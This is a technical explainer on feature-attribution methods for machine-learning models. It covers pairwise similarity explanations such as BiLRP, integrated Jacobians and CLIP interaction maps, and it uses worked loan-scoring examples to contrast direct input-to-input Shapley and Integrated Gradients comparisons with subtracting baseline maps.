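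The next step rewrites the expression as a double integral. Its integrand is the mixed second derivative, the rate at which the effect of a feature in the first input changes as a feature in the second input changes. In a twin encoder each embedding depends on only one of the inputs, so the double integral splits into a product of two ordinary ones. The entry for feature i of a and feature j of b is

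Aᵢⱼ = Σₖ [(aᵢ − a′ᵢ) × Jₖᵢ(a)] × [(bⱼ − b′ⱼ) × Jₖⱼ(b)].

Here Jₖᵢ(a) is the average rate at which the k-th embedding number changes with feature i along the straight line from a′ to a. Möller and his co-authors call the matrix of these averages an integrated Jacobian. Each term in square brackets is an ordinary Integrated Gradients attribution for one embedding number. One therefore computes a map for every number in both embeddings and, for each embedding number, multiplies every entry in the first input's map by every entry in the second's. Each feature pair's score is the sum of its products over all embedding numbers. For "good" and "bad", the first embedding number gives 2 × (−1) and the second gives 0 × 0, which add up to the −2 in the table.

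The entries add up to the four-term expression. This equals the similarity score only if the other three terms are zero, which holds when each baseline has zero similarity to every input. In the example, an empty review meets this condition because its embedding is (0, 0). Real encoders have no obvious input of this kind, so Möller and colleagues use a text of meaningless filler tokens as the baseline and subtract its embedding from all others. They also replace the cosine with the dot product, since the cosine is undefined for an embedding of zeros.

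These changes alter the scores, so the model needs further training. On a benchmark of sentence pairs with human similarity ratings, cosine scores from the best ordinary model had a rank correlation of 0.876 with the ratings, compared with 0.859 for the adjusted version. However, the table breaks down the adjusted model's dot product, which had a correlation of 0.826.

A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) by hundreds of numbers. Summing over those numbers reduces the table of feature pairs to one entry per pair of tokens. In one example, the resulting table links "not" and "good" in one sentence with "bad" in the other.

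The tables also show how widely the evidence for a score is spread. Across 1,000 test pairs, the strongest 5% of entries added up to 77% of the score on average, but with a standard deviation of 133 percentage points. The standard deviation fell below 5 points only when Möller and colleagues included at least 78% of the entries. A figure that shows only the few strongest links between two sentences can therefore badly misrepresent the reasons for their score.

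### Passing relevance backwards

An earlier method, BiLRP, produces the same kind of table without a path from a baseline. *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (Eberle, Büttner and colleagues, 2020) bases it on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts with the value of one output and passes it back through the network, layer by layer, to the input features. At each layer, it divides a neuron's share among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to their contributions.

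BiLRP runs LRP once for every embedding number of each input, then multiplies and adds the maps as above:

Rᵢⱼ = Σₖ LRPᵢ(eₖ, a) × LRPⱼ(eₖ, b).

The setting γ gives extra weight to positive connections, which makes the result less noisy. With γ = 0, BiLRP reduces to a simpler method, Hessian × Product, which multiplies each pair of feature values by the mixed second derivative at the inputs. Eberle and co-authors prove that, for ReLU networks with no constant terms, the BiLRP entries add up to the similarity score.

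Explanations are hard to test because the right answer is usually unknown. Eberle and colleagues therefore trained a network to count the matches between two sequences of six digits, a task where they knew which pairs deserved credit. BiLRP's scores matched the correct pairs more closely than those of Hessian × Product and two cruder methods, and were most accurate when γ was small but not zero.

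Vasileiou and Eberle ran a similar test on language in *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models* (2024). They trained a model to count the nouns that two sentences share and compared each method's table with the true matches. The average cosine agreement was 0.81 for BiLRP, 0.62 for Hessian × Product and 0.67 for multiplying the token embeddings directly. The model's counts were imperfect (their rank correlation with the true counts was 0.89 on new sentences), so some of BiLRP's remaining disagreement may come from the model.

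On models without a known answer, BiLRP revealed several unexpected matches. In a similarity model built on the image classifier VGG-16, BiLRP linked a horse's muzzle to a sheep's head. For two frames of a football video, much of the similarity came from a corner flag behind the player. In biomedical texts, Vasileiou and Eberle found that two of their three models relied mainly on repeated or closely related words, such as "leukemia" with "leukemia". They suggest that this reliance on word overlap works for texts that are similar, but not for pairs that share vocabulary and differ in meaning.

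### Images and captions

CLIP models compare an image with a text, using a separate encoder for each, and their training pulls the embeddings of an image and its caption together. The derivation above still works because it requires only that the encoders run separately. Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024) apply it to CLIP in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions*, using a black image and a text of filler tokens as baselines. They leave the model unchanged and assume that the three baseline terms are close to zero, so the table adds up to the score only approximately.

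Each row of the table now stands for a patch of the image and each column for a token of the caption. Selecting the column for "dog" gives a map of the patches that match that word. Moeller and colleagues tested such maps on about 3,500 image-caption pairs with hand-drawn boxes around the objects. With OpenAI's original CLIP model, the strongest patch lay inside the correct box in 79.0% of cases, compared with 54.6% for the next-best method. With a CLIP model trained on another dataset, the figure was 63.3%, and it rose to 83.2% after further training on similar pictures. Since the method stayed the same, a poor map can reflect a weakness in the model.

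The negative entries are also informative. When a caption named two objects in a picture, the entry linking a word to the object it named was positive in 97.1% of cases, and the entry linking it to the other object was negative in 65.6%. About half of the worst failures came from scenes such as bathrooms or baseball fields, where the same objects usually appear together.

*Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, by Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), presents FIxLIP, a method that hides random sets of image patches and caption tokens, records the similarity each time, and fits a formula to the results. The formula has a constant, a number for each patch or token, and a number for each pair, including pairs within the image or within the caption. Each patch or token stays visible with probability p, and a higher p keeps the test inputs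 closer to ordinary ones.

One test shows what single attribution maps miss. It joins four photographs into one image, pairs that image with a caption naming the objects in one to four of them, and measures how much of the attribution has the correct sign: positive between a word and the photograph it describes, negative between that word and the others. A random explanation scores 0.25.

| Method | Kind of explanation | 1 object | 4 objects |
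|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP | one number per feature | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| Shapley values | one number per feature | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| Moeller and colleagues | pairs | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| FIxLIP (p = 0.7) | pairs | 0.83 | 0.85 |

When the caption names four objects, the single maps do little better than chance because they give a patch the same score for every word in the caption.

FIxLIP did better in another test, which removed the patches and tokens that each explanation ranked as most or least important and measured how the similarity changed. Baniecki and colleagues think the older method did poorly because it leaves out the effects of single tokens and of pairs within one input. The four-term expression does remove whatever one input contributes on its own. That matters little for finding which region goes with which word, but predicting the score after hiding part of an image requires a formula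 that includes those effects. In one picture, FIxLIP's strongest link was between the text token "doll" and a patch showing the word "dollar".

*Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (Shankar, von der Malsburg and Padó, August 2026) compares these tables with human eye movements. It uses 18 pictures from a 1999 experiment in which people heard sentences such as "The boy will eat the cake". On hearing "eat", people tended to look at the cake before the speaker named it. When the verb was "move", which fits every object in the picture, they did not single out the cake.

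Attributions from four unmodified CLIP models followed the same pattern. The researchers rescaled each map to add up to 1 and measured how much more attribution the cake received than the average of the other objects. Before the sentence named the cake, this gap was 0.267 larger with "eat" than with "move" (p < 0.001). The difference between the verbs almost vanished once the cake was named. The researchers acknowledge that the models may simply associate "eat" with cake, and that the human data don't rule this out for people either.

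Two choices weaken the result. The researchers set all negative entries to zero because this worked best of the options they tried, although the experiments on mismatched objects suggest that negative entries are meaningful. They also excluded a fifth model, whose maps gave the target object negative values.

### Position and cost

Unlike the join, a table of pairs works even when the inputs are not aligned. An ear at the top left of one photograph can match an ear at the bottom right of another. Eberle and colleagues used BiLRP to check a model that compares astronomical tables in books from the 15th to 17th centuries. They found that the model matched the same digits even where they were in different places on the two pages. A general-purpose image network did not distinguish the digits, and part of its similarity score came from the tables' borders.

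This flexibility takes a lot of computation. Both BiLRP and integrated Jacobians need a backward pass through the network for every number in each input's embedding. With 768 numbers per embedding, that is 1,536 passes, which took Vasileiou and Eberle about two minutes per sentence pair on a graphics card with 12 gigabytes of memory. They note that one can store a sentence's maps and reuse them when the sentence appears again. Eberle and colleagues reduced the computation by compressing the embeddings to 100 numbers.

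Integrated Jacobians must also repeat the passes at each step along the path. In one model, Möller and colleagues needed only 50 steps to explain the score in terms of a late layer, with an average error of 0.005. For the earliest layers, even 2,500 steps were not enough. FIxLIP avoids backward passes but needs many scores, because a CLIP model with 196 patches and 30 tokens has 25,425 pairs. The two encoders run separately, so 1,000 masked images and 1,000 masked captions can be paired to give a million scores. This pairing made the whole computation about five times faster.

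To save time, researchers often attribute the score to a late layer instead of the input. At that layer, the network has already mixed information between positions, so the row for "coffee" may partly reflect the word "good" beside it. Opitz and colleagues warn that this mixing can mislead people interpreting the results of methods that match tokens at the last layer.

### Similarity and class membership

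Evidence that two inputs are similar is not evidence that they belong to the same class. Suppose a classifier judges whether a review is favourable using only the first number of its embedding. It gives "good coffee" a score of 3 and "bad coffee" a score of 0. Their similarity of 4 comes entirely from the second number, so it is no reason to think that both are favourable. Conversely, inputs with embeddings (1, 3) and (1, −3) get the same favourable score of 1, but their similarity is −8.

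A class score weights each embedding number by its importance for the class, while a dot product counts every number on which the inputs agree. So the horse's muzzle and the sheep's head contributed to similarity even though the animals belong to different classes. Two photographs of horses might likewise be similar mainly because both show grass.

CLIP can also classify images by using a caption such as "a photo of a horse" to represent a class. The similarity between a photograph and that caption is then a class score, and the table shows which patches support it. Two photographs give two tables, each comparing one photograph with the caption, so neither table compares the photographs with each other.

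## What does a map show when one input is the baseline for the other?

A table of feature pairs explains how similar two inputs are. An ordinary attribution map can explain why a model treated them differently if it uses the second input as the baseline for the first. To answer Ben's question, the map compares Anna with Ben himself rather than with an average applicant or one whose values are all zero.

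Zhang and colleagues build their anti-join from two such maps, to highlight the features that led the network to put two inputs in different classes. For inputs a and b,

anti-joinᵢ = ( φᵢ(a; b), φᵢ(b; a) ),

where φᵢ(a; b) is feature i's Shapley value when a is the input and b is the baseline. The paper illustrates the operation with pairs of CIFAR10 pictures. One picture in each pair is an ordinary one that the network classifies correctly, and the other is adversarial, meaning that someone has altered it to make the network misclassify it.

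By completeness, the first map adds up to f(a) − f(b) and the second to f(b) − f(a). For the bank's approval score, the two maps are:

| | Income | Debt | Years | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna's values | 5 | 1 | 4 | |
| Ben's values | 2 | 3 | 4 | |
| Anna against Ben | 6 | 6 | 0 | 12 |
| Ben against Anna | −6 | −6 | 0 | −12 |

Anna's approval score is 11 and Ben's is −1. With Ben as the baseline, Anna's map attributes 6 points of the 12-point gap to her higher income and 6 to her lower debt. Because this model is linear, computing both maps against an all-zeros baseline and subtracting Ben's from Anna's would give the same numbers. The two procedures can disagree when features interact.

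A direct comparison shows which differences between two inputs influenced the prediction. Geiger and colleagues point out that subtracting one image from another doesn't show this, only where the images differ. If the bank's form also asked for a phone number, Anna's and Ben's numbers would differ, but the direct comparison would give that feature zero because the model ignores it.

### Features with the same value

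Anna and Ben have both been in their jobs for 4 years, so this feature gets zero in both maps, as does any feature that equals its baseline value. Its Shapley value is zero because switching it from 4 to 4 never changes the score. Integrated Gradients also gives zero because it multiplies by the difference between the two values. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) includes this zero as part of a requirement in one of its characterisations of the method.

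In a direct comparison, it is useful that features with the same value in both inputs get zero attribution. Lipton's difference condition also leaves out whatever the two cases have in common. For ordinary maps, researchers often treat this zero as a fault. Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, call it "baseline blindness" and recommend averaging the maps from many random-noise baselines.

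A feature with the same value in both inputs gets zero attribution but can still be relevant. Xu, Chau and Burden (2025), in *From Abstract to Actionable*, call such features "dummy pairs" and note that they determine the conditions under which the model evaluates the other features. If another bank's score were income multiplied by years in the job, Anna's 3 extra units of income would be worth 12 points, because she and Ben have both worked for 4 years. If both had worked for one year, the same difference in income would be worth 3 points, and in both cases the attribution for years would be zero.

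Equal-valued features also reduce the computation needed for the Shapley value, because they don't need to be switched. An exact calculation with 20 features needs about a million hybrid inputs, but only 256 if 12 of those features are equal. If only one feature differs, its attribution is the whole difference in score.

Some attribution methods give credit to features that have the same value in both inputs. Kavak and Wachinger show that these features get zero credit on any path where each feature moves steadily from its baseline value to its input value, but that they can get nonzero credit on paths that leave this range. For example, suppose the score is x₁ × x₂, and a path from (0, 1) to (1, 1) first raises x₂ to 2, then raises x₁ to 1, and finally lowers x₂ back to 1. The score changes by 0, then 2, then −1, so x₁ receives 2 points and x₂ receives −1, although x₂ is the same in both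 inputs. A path generated by an image model can leave the range in this way.

With the Shapley value or Integrated Gradients, a direct comparison cannot serve as a shared-evidence map, because the map for two identical applications would be zero everywhere. The bank also approved Clara, and the map of Anna against Clara is (4, −3, 0). Years in the job count towards approval for both women but get a 0, and income gets only the 4 points by which the two women differ.

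### Why the second map repeats the first

In the table for Anna and Ben, each map is the negative of the other. This is true of every model, including those with interactions, as long as both maps explain the same score. The earlier score x₁ × x₂ is 3 for a = (3, 1) and 2 for b = (1, 2). The table for this score shows how much it changes when each feature switches from its value in one input to its value in the other.

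| Order of switching | From b to a | From a to b |
|---|---|---|
| x₁, then x₂ | x₁: +4, x₂: −3 | x₁: −2, x₂: +1 |
| x₂, then x₁ | x₁: +2, x₂: −1 | x₁: −4, x₂: +3 |
| Average | x₁: +3, x₂: −2 | x₁: −3, x₂: +2 |

Going from b to a by switching x₁ first passes through the hybrid (3, 2). Going back from a to b by switching x₂ first passes through the same hybrid, so each feature's switch changes the output by the same amount with the opposite sign. The Shapley value averages these changes over all orders, and each order has such a reverse, so swapping the input and the baseline flips the sign of every attribution.

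The general proof uses the formula for the Shapley value. Let N be the set of all n features, and let v(S) be the score of the hybrid that takes the features in S from a and the rest from b. If a becomes the baseline, the hybrid that takes S from b takes all other features from a, so its score is v(N∖S). Swapping the inputs therefore replaces each set of features with its complement. Now let S be a set without feature i, and let T contain every feature that is neither in S nor i itself. When i joins S on the way from a to b, the score changes by

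v(T) − v(T ∪ {i}),

which is the negative of the change when i joins T on the way from b to a. The two changes also have the same weight. T has n − |S| − 1 members, and putting this number in place of |S| in the weight |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! only swaps the two factorials. As S runs through all the sets without i, so does T. The two sums therefore have the same terms with opposite signs, and

φᵢ(b; a) = −φᵢ(a; b).

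In Integrated Gradients, swapping the input and the baseline reverses the sign of each feature's contribution. The straight line from a to b contains the same points as the line from b to a, so feature i has the same average gradient on both. Its contribution is that average multiplied by its change in value, which switches from aᵢ − bᵢ to bᵢ − aᵢ.

Xu and colleagues list this property as "additive inverse". In their example, if a house's extra floor area adds some number of dollars compared with a second house, it subtracts the same number when the comparison is reversed.

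Both proofs depend on treating the two directions alike. A method that always switched x₁ first would give (4, −3) in one direction and (−2, 1) in the other, which are not negatives of each other. Estimates from randomly sampled orders can also fail to be exact negatives. This mismatch is sampling error and carries no information about the model. Using the same orders in reverse for the second direction avoids it.

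*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* plots absolute values, which would make the two halves of an anti-join look identical. Drawing only positive values can hide the repetition. The map (3, −2) then shows only x₁, and its negative shows only x₂. The second picture displays what the first left out, though it seems to add new information.

Zhang and colleagues use the same f in both halves of their formula but do not specify which class's score it represents. The second map adds information only if it explains a different score from the first, so if f is one fixed score, a single map is enough.

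### Which score to compare

When the model puts a and b in different classes, there are three obvious scores to explain: the score for a's class, the score for b's class, and the margin between the two. Here are all three for Anna, with Ben as the baseline:

| Score | Anna's score | Ben's score | Income | Debt | Years | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval (Anna's class) | 11 | −1 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 12 |
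| Refusal (Ben's class) | 4 | 12 | 0 | −8 | 0 | −8 |
| Margin of approval over refusal | 7 | −13 | 6 | 14 | 0 | 20 |

Income and debt matter equally in the approval score. The refusal score depends only on debt. Debt accounts for 14 of the 20 points in the margin because Ben's higher debt both lowers his approval score and raises his refusal score. The margin fits his question best because he asked about both outcomes: why the model approved Anna and why it refused him.

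If a's class has the higher score for a, and b's class has the higher score for b, the margin is positive for a and negative for b, so the direct comparison is also guaranteed a positive total to explain. A single class score does not guarantee this. Suppose input a scores 5 for "cat" and 3 for "dog", while input b scores 6 for "cat" and 9 for "dog". The model labels a as a cat and b as a dog, even though b has the higher cat score. A map of the cat score for a against b would add up to −1, which does not explain why only a was labeled a cat.

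Explaining each input's own class avoids the repetition in the anti-join. The map of Anna's approval against Ben is (6, 6, 0), and the map of Ben's refusal against Anna is (0, 8, 0). They add up to (6, 14, 0), the map of the margin. The two maps always add up to the margin's map with the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients, because the margin's map is the approval map minus the refusal map, both for Anna against Ben, and swapping Anna and Ben flips the sign of the refusal map. The two halves of the anti-join then split the margin into the parts that come from approval and refusal.

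That separation can reveal effects that the margin hides. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (Visser, Roberts and Hammer, 2026) applied Integrated Gradients to the margin between two classes for single images, using visual concepts extracted from a network's internal representation as features. For beagles and English foxhounds, which the network often confuses, several important concepts raised both class scores, so their effects partly cancelled in the margin. For beagles and Rhodesian ridgebacks, which it confuses less often, more of the concepts clearly favoured "beagle". The paper therefore split each concept's contribution into its effects on the two class scores. A comparison of two inputs needs the same split, because a feature that raises both scores by 10 points gets zero in the margin, just like a feature that affects neither score.

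A margin between two classes also ignores every other class, so the approval–refusal margin leaves out referral to a loan officer. *DiffGradCAM* (2025) offers alternatives for models with many classes, such as subtracting the average of all the other class scores. For Anna's approval score, this gives 11 − (8 + 4)/2 = 5. Another version gives the strongest competing class the most weight, which suits cases where that class dominates the other competing classes.

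An attribution map can also explain the class's probability, which many classifiers compute from the scores of all the classes. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) notes that a gradient-based explanation of the probability is already a weighted contrast with the other classes. But probabilities level off near 0 and 1. In a two-class model, margins of 7 and 14 both usually correspond to probabilities above 99.9%, so a direct comparison of two such inputs would have almost no difference in probability to divide among the features, even though the scores are far apart.

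### An average of many direct comparisons

Many ordinary attribution maps are also built from direct comparisons. These maps use a population as the baseline, such as all the applicants in the training data, instead of a single input. Merrick and Taly (2019) show in *The Explanation Game* that each such map is an average of maps that compare the input with one member of the population at a time. They call the calculation behind each of these one-to-one maps a single-reference game.

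Their example is a model that helps a moving company choose whom to hire. Its two features are whether an applicant is male and whether the applicant is a good lifter, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The model gives a score of 1 to men who are good lifters and 0 to everyone else. The table explains the score of an applicant with the values (1, 1) by comparing him with each kind of applicant in the data.

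| Reference (male, good lifter) | Reference's score | Share of applicants | Credit to "male" | Credit to "good lifter" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted average | 0.5 | | 0.05 | 0.45 |

When the baseline is a woman who is not a good lifter, the applicant needed both of his advantages, being a man and lifting well, so they share the credit. When it is a man who is not a good lifter, the two differ only in lifting, which gets all the credit. When it is an applicant with the same values, there is no difference to explain. The weighted average of these maps, (0.05, 0.45), is the map that KernelSHAP, a widely used Shapley method, is designed to compute for this applicant. Its values add up to 0.5, the difference between his score of 1 and the population's average score of 0.5.

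The averaging works because the Shapley formula only adds and subtracts scores with fixed weights, so averaging the scores over the population first gives the same result as computing a separate map for each reference and averaging the maps. Integrated Gradients has the same property.

The model treats its two features symmetrically, yet lifting gets nine times as much credit as being male. A feature gets no credit when it has the same value in both inputs, and nine out of ten applicants are men, so being male gets no credit in nine out of ten comparisons. Someone checking the model for sex discrimination might conclude from the average that being male hardly matters, although the model never recommends a woman. A comparison with a woman who is a good lifter would give all the credit to being male, but the data include no such applicant.

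Weighting the references differently changes the map. Merrick and Taly also examine a method called IME, which gives every possible combination of values the same weight, whether or not it occurs in the data. The four references then include the woman who is a good lifter, and the average is (0.375, 0.375), which restores the symmetry here. In a model of people's incomes, however, IME gave almost all the credit to capital gains, because it compared the person with many unrealistic people who had large gains.

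An average can also hide large effects with opposite signs. For a model that predicted 210 bicycle rentals for one hour, the time of day received an average attribution of only 3 rentals, because it raised the prediction with some references and lowered it with others. Yet it had the largest attribution, ignoring signs, in more than 60% of the individual comparisons. Merrick and Taly therefore advise looking at the spread of the attributions before relying on the average.

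The average is also uncertain when it comes from a sample. With 100 references, the estimate for the time of day was −10 rentals, with a 95% confidence interval from −36 to 15. With the full test set, the interval shrank to between 0 and 5.1. A comparison with one chosen reference has no such sampling error, but its result applies only to that reference.

The baseline can be a group of inputs chosen to fit the question, rather than a single reference or the whole population. To explain why grading software gave a student a B+, Merrick and Taly suggest comparing her work with submissions that received an A−, the next grade up. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) applies a similar idea to microscope slides of tissue, drawing the baseline from slides without tumours to explain why a model found one. According to the paper, random samples from the whole dataset work less well because they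 may belong to the same class as the input.

### What people can do with a direct comparison

A direct comparison of x with a reference r answers the question "Why f(x) rather than f(r)?", as Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) put it in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. They warn that the answer does not tell people how to get a better result. In the hiring example, a woman who is not a good lifter would see that lifting accounts for half of the gap between her score and that of the man the model recommended. If she became a good lifter, her score would still be 0. Changing her lifting ability to match his adds nothing if sex has not yet been changed, and 1 point if it has. The Shapley value of 0.5 is the average of the two, so it does not describe the effect of any single change she could make.

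Kumar and colleagues also object that some of the hybrid inputs could never occur. Suppose the bank's form included the ratio of debt to income, which is 0.2 for Anna and 1.5 for Ben. A hybrid with Anna's income and debt and Ben's ratio describes an applicant who cannot exist, but the model's score for that applicant would still affect the map. Xu and colleagues recommend choosing a reference that resembles the input, which makes such hybrids less likely.

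Zhang and colleagues tested whether direct comparisons help people understand models, but their user study used the anti-join to compare two models on one input instead of two inputs on one model. They trained two VGG19 networks on CIFAR10 and chose 50 pictures on which the networks disagreed. Each network was right about half of them. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, had to identify the correct predictions using either an ordinary map for each network or an anti-join meant to show which features led to the different predictions. The anti-join increased their accuracy by about 30%.

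According to the paper's introduction, workers needed over 29% less time, but according to its results section, there was no significant change in time. The gain in accuracy is therefore the clearer result.

It is still weak evidence for direct comparisons between inputs, because the formula for two models is different. For models f and h, it averages

f(x with S and i) − h(x with S)

over sets of features S, with all other features at a common baseline. Zhang and colleagues describe this as the difference between feature i's contributions to the two models, but the formula does not compute that difference. If both models ignore feature i, its contribution to each is zero, yet the formula gives it the average difference between the models' scores. For a model that always outputs 1 and another that always outputs 0, every pixel would receive a full point. If the study used the formula as printed,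 its maps could highlight pixels that neither network relied on, and the workers' improvement would not show that comparing two inputs directly helps people see what separates them.

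## Why does subtracting two maps differ from comparing the inputs directly?

For Anna and Ben, the direct comparison gave the same numbers as explaining each approval score against an all-zeros baseline and subtracting one map from the other. The result of that subtraction is a difference of baseline maps. For inputs a and b and a common baseline x′, its entry for feature i is

Dᵢ = φᵢ(a; x′) − φᵢ(b; x′),

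while the direct comparison has the entry φᵢ(a; b). Here φ can be either the Shapley value or Integrated Gradients.

Both maps have the same total. By completeness, the entries of D add up to

[f(a) − f(x′)] − [f(b) − f(x′)] = f(a) − f(b),

because the baseline's score cancels. The direct comparison adds up to f(a) − f(b) as well. But the two procedures can divide this gap very differently among the features, and a check of the total will not reveal it.

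### Models for which the procedures agree

Suppose the score is a constant plus a sum of functions that each depend on one feature:

f(x) = c + g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + gₙ(xₙ).

The functions need not be straight lines. A score that adds the square root of income to a penalty for debt above some limit has this form. Switching feature i from its baseline value to aᵢ then changes the score by gᵢ(aᵢ) − gᵢ(x′ᵢ), whatever values the other features have. Every order of switching gives the same change, so this is the Shapley value. Integrated Gradients gives the same number, since the gradient for feature i depends only on that feature. Subtracting the two maps gives

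[gᵢ(aᵢ) − gᵢ(x′ᵢ)] − [gᵢ(bᵢ) − gᵢ(x′ᵢ)] = gᵢ(aᵢ) − gᵢ(bᵢ),

which is the direct comparison's entry for that feature.

For a fixed baseline, the two procedures agree on every pair of inputs only if the model is a sum of one-feature functions. Suppose they do agree on every pair. If inputs a and b have the same value for feature i, the direct comparison gives that feature zero, so its attributions in the two baseline maps must be equal. A feature's attribution against the baseline therefore depends only on that feature's value. By completeness, the model's score is the baseline's score plus these attributions, so it is a sum of one-feature functions. If a model has any interaction between features, the procedures must therefore disagree on at least some pairs of inputs.

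### An example with a product

The other bank from above multiplies income by years in the job to get its score. Dora has an income of 3 and Emil an income of 1, and both have been in their jobs for 2 years. Dora's score is 6 and Emil's is 2, so the gap to explain is 4 points.

As in the earlier example of x₁ × x₂, a baseline of (0, 0) makes the two features share each score equally. The Shapley values are therefore (3, 3) for Dora and (1, 1) for Emil, and the difference of baseline maps is (2, 2).

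Integrated Gradients gives the same maps. The gradient for each feature is the other feature's value, so the average gradients for income and years are 1 and 1.5 along the path to Dora, and 1 and 0.5 along the path to Emil. Multiplying them by the applicants' values gives (3, 3) for Dora and (1, 1) for Emil.

Comparing Dora directly with Emil gives (4, 0) under both methods, so income accounts for the whole gap. Only income changes, from 1 to 3, and each unit adds 2 points because both applicants have 2 years in the job. Subtracting the maps instead assigns half of the gap to years in the job, even though the applicants have the same number.

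How much it gives depends on the baseline:

| Baseline (income, years) | Dora's map | Emil's map | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (3, 3) | (1, 1) | (2, 2) |
| (0, 2) | (6, 0) | (2, 0) | (4, 0) |
| (4, 4) | (−3, −7) | (−9, −5) | (6, −2) |

The last baseline has the income and years of the first bank's average applicant. With it, Dora's time in the job appears to count against her relative to Emil, who has worked just as long. Both fall 2 years short of the average applicant, and the shortfall counts more against Dora because the bank multiplies it by a higher income. In general, if the baseline has r years in the job, the difference for this pair is (2 + r, 2 − r).

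Subtracting the two maps gives the direct comparison when Emil is the baseline for both. Emil's map is then zero everywhere, so subtracting it leaves Dora's map unchanged.

### The detour through the baseline

For Integrated Gradients, the disagreement comes from the route between the two inputs. Swapping an input with its baseline reverses the sign of every attribution, so −φᵢ(b; x′) equals φᵢ(x′; b). The difference of baseline maps is therefore

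Dᵢ = φᵢ(x′; b) + φᵢ(a; x′).

The first term adds up the gradient from b to the baseline x′, and the second from x′ to a. Subtracting the maps therefore follows a path from b through x′ to a, while direct comparison follows the straight line from b to a. Both paths have the same endpoints, so they give the same total change in the score, but they can divide that change differently among the features.

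The table follows years in the job along each route from Emil to Dora:

| Part of the route | Change in years | Average points per year | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| From Emil to (0, 0) | −2 | 0.5 | −1 |
| From (0, 0) to Dora | +2 | 1.5 | +3 |
| Whole detour | 0 | | +2 |
| Straight from Emil to Dora | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The detour removes the 2 years while income is low and adds them back while income is higher. The loss and the gain don't cancel, so the remaining 2 points go to the number of years, even though it ends where it began. On the straight line, the number of years stays constant.

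The same argument holds for the Shapley value, except that each feature switches in a single step instead of changing along a continuous path. Subtracting the maps amounts to switching every feature from Emil's value to the baseline's, then from the baseline's to Dora's, averaging over the possible orders in each stage. Direct comparison switches only income, once, because Emil and Dora have the same value for the years feature.

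*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) examines paths that are not monotone, meaning that some feature reverses direction along the way. A straight line is always monotone. The detour through the baseline is monotone only if the baseline's value for every feature lies between the two inputs' values, so where the inputs share a value, the baseline must share it too. Attributions along non-monotone paths are still complete, but they lose two guarantees.

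If a score never falls when a feature rises, monotone paths never give a negative attribution to a feature that increased or stayed the same. Other paths can give such a feature a negative attribution, as happened with the baseline (4, 4), even though Dora has at least as much income and as many years as Emil. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* makes the guarantee for monotone paths a requirement, called non-decreasing positivity, and proves that methods satisfying it and three other requirements are averages over monotone paths.

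Subtracting maps can also break the other guarantee, that if two inputs differ in only one feature and have different scores, that feature gets some credit. Suppose the bank recorded years relative to some standard, so values could be negative. With a baseline of (0, −2), Dora's map would be (0, 6) and Emil's (0, 2). The difference, (0, 4), would give no credit to income, even though it is the only feature that differs between them.

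These failures arise only when someone reads the difference as showing what changed between the inputs. Each baseline map on its own follows a straight line and keeps both guarantees.

Comparing the inputs directly still leaves a choice of path between them. Mei and Lin (2026), in *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes*, study banks that must explain why a credit-loss forecast changed between runs. Analysts commonly replace the old inputs one at a time in a single order, and the order affects each input's share of the change. If Finn has an income of 1 and 1 year in the job, Dora scores 5 points more than him. Switching income first gives the map (2, 3), and switching years first gives (4, 1). The Shapley value averages the two to (3, 2), and Integrated Gradients gives the same result here. Mei and Lin note that Integrated Gradients avoids the choice of order but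 still depends on the path. However, any monotone path gives zero to a feature that the inputs share, so the choice of path cannot produce the 2 points for years in Dora's comparison with Emil.

### Choosing between the two

The difference of (2, 2) is a misleading answer for Emil, who wants to know what Dora has that he lacks. But it does show, unlike the direct comparison, that the same 2 years in the job contribute 3 points to Dora's score and only 1 to his, measured against the all-zeros baseline. This would matter to an auditor checking whether the bank rewards experience equally at all incomes. Subtraction can therefore show that an unchanged feature contributes differently to the two scores, while direct comparison shows which changes produced the gap.

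Changes in role matter when a model uses a moving window of data. Suppose a hospital model predicts a patient's risk from the last four hourly measurements. An hour later, one measurement has entered the window and one has left. The other three have the same values but are now older, so the model may treat them differently. *Delta-XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2025) proves that the difference between two baseline maps splits the change in the prediction into three parts: the new measurements, the removed ones, and the changed attributions of those in both windows, which the paper calls a delayed effect.

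Their theorem requires an attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is linear if its map of the difference between two scores equals the difference between their maps. The Shapley value and Integrated Gradients are both linear in this sense, even when the network is highly nonlinear. Kim and colleagues warn that subtraction can give misleading results for methods that are not, such as Dynamask, which learns a mask over the input.

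The theorem justifies subtraction as an explanation of a larger function, which takes both windows and returns the second prediction minus the first. It does not prove that subtraction and direct comparison agree for all networks. For the bank, the larger function takes four numbers and returns Dora's score minus Emil's. Against a baseline of four zeros, its map is (3, 3) for Dora's features and (−1, −1) for Emil's. Adding the two entries for each feature gives (2, 2) again, while the direct comparison still gives (4, 0).

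Subtraction also has two practical advantages. Kim and colleagues point out that one can reuse a map in every comparison that involves the same input. Explaining all pairs among 100 inputs takes 100 baseline maps, but 4,950 direct comparisons. And differences of baseline maps add up over a chain of comparisons, which direct comparisons may fail to do:

| Comparison | Difference of maps, baseline (0, 0) | Direct comparison |
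|---|---|---|
| Dora and Emil | (2, 2) | (4, 0) |
| Emil and Finn | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 1) |
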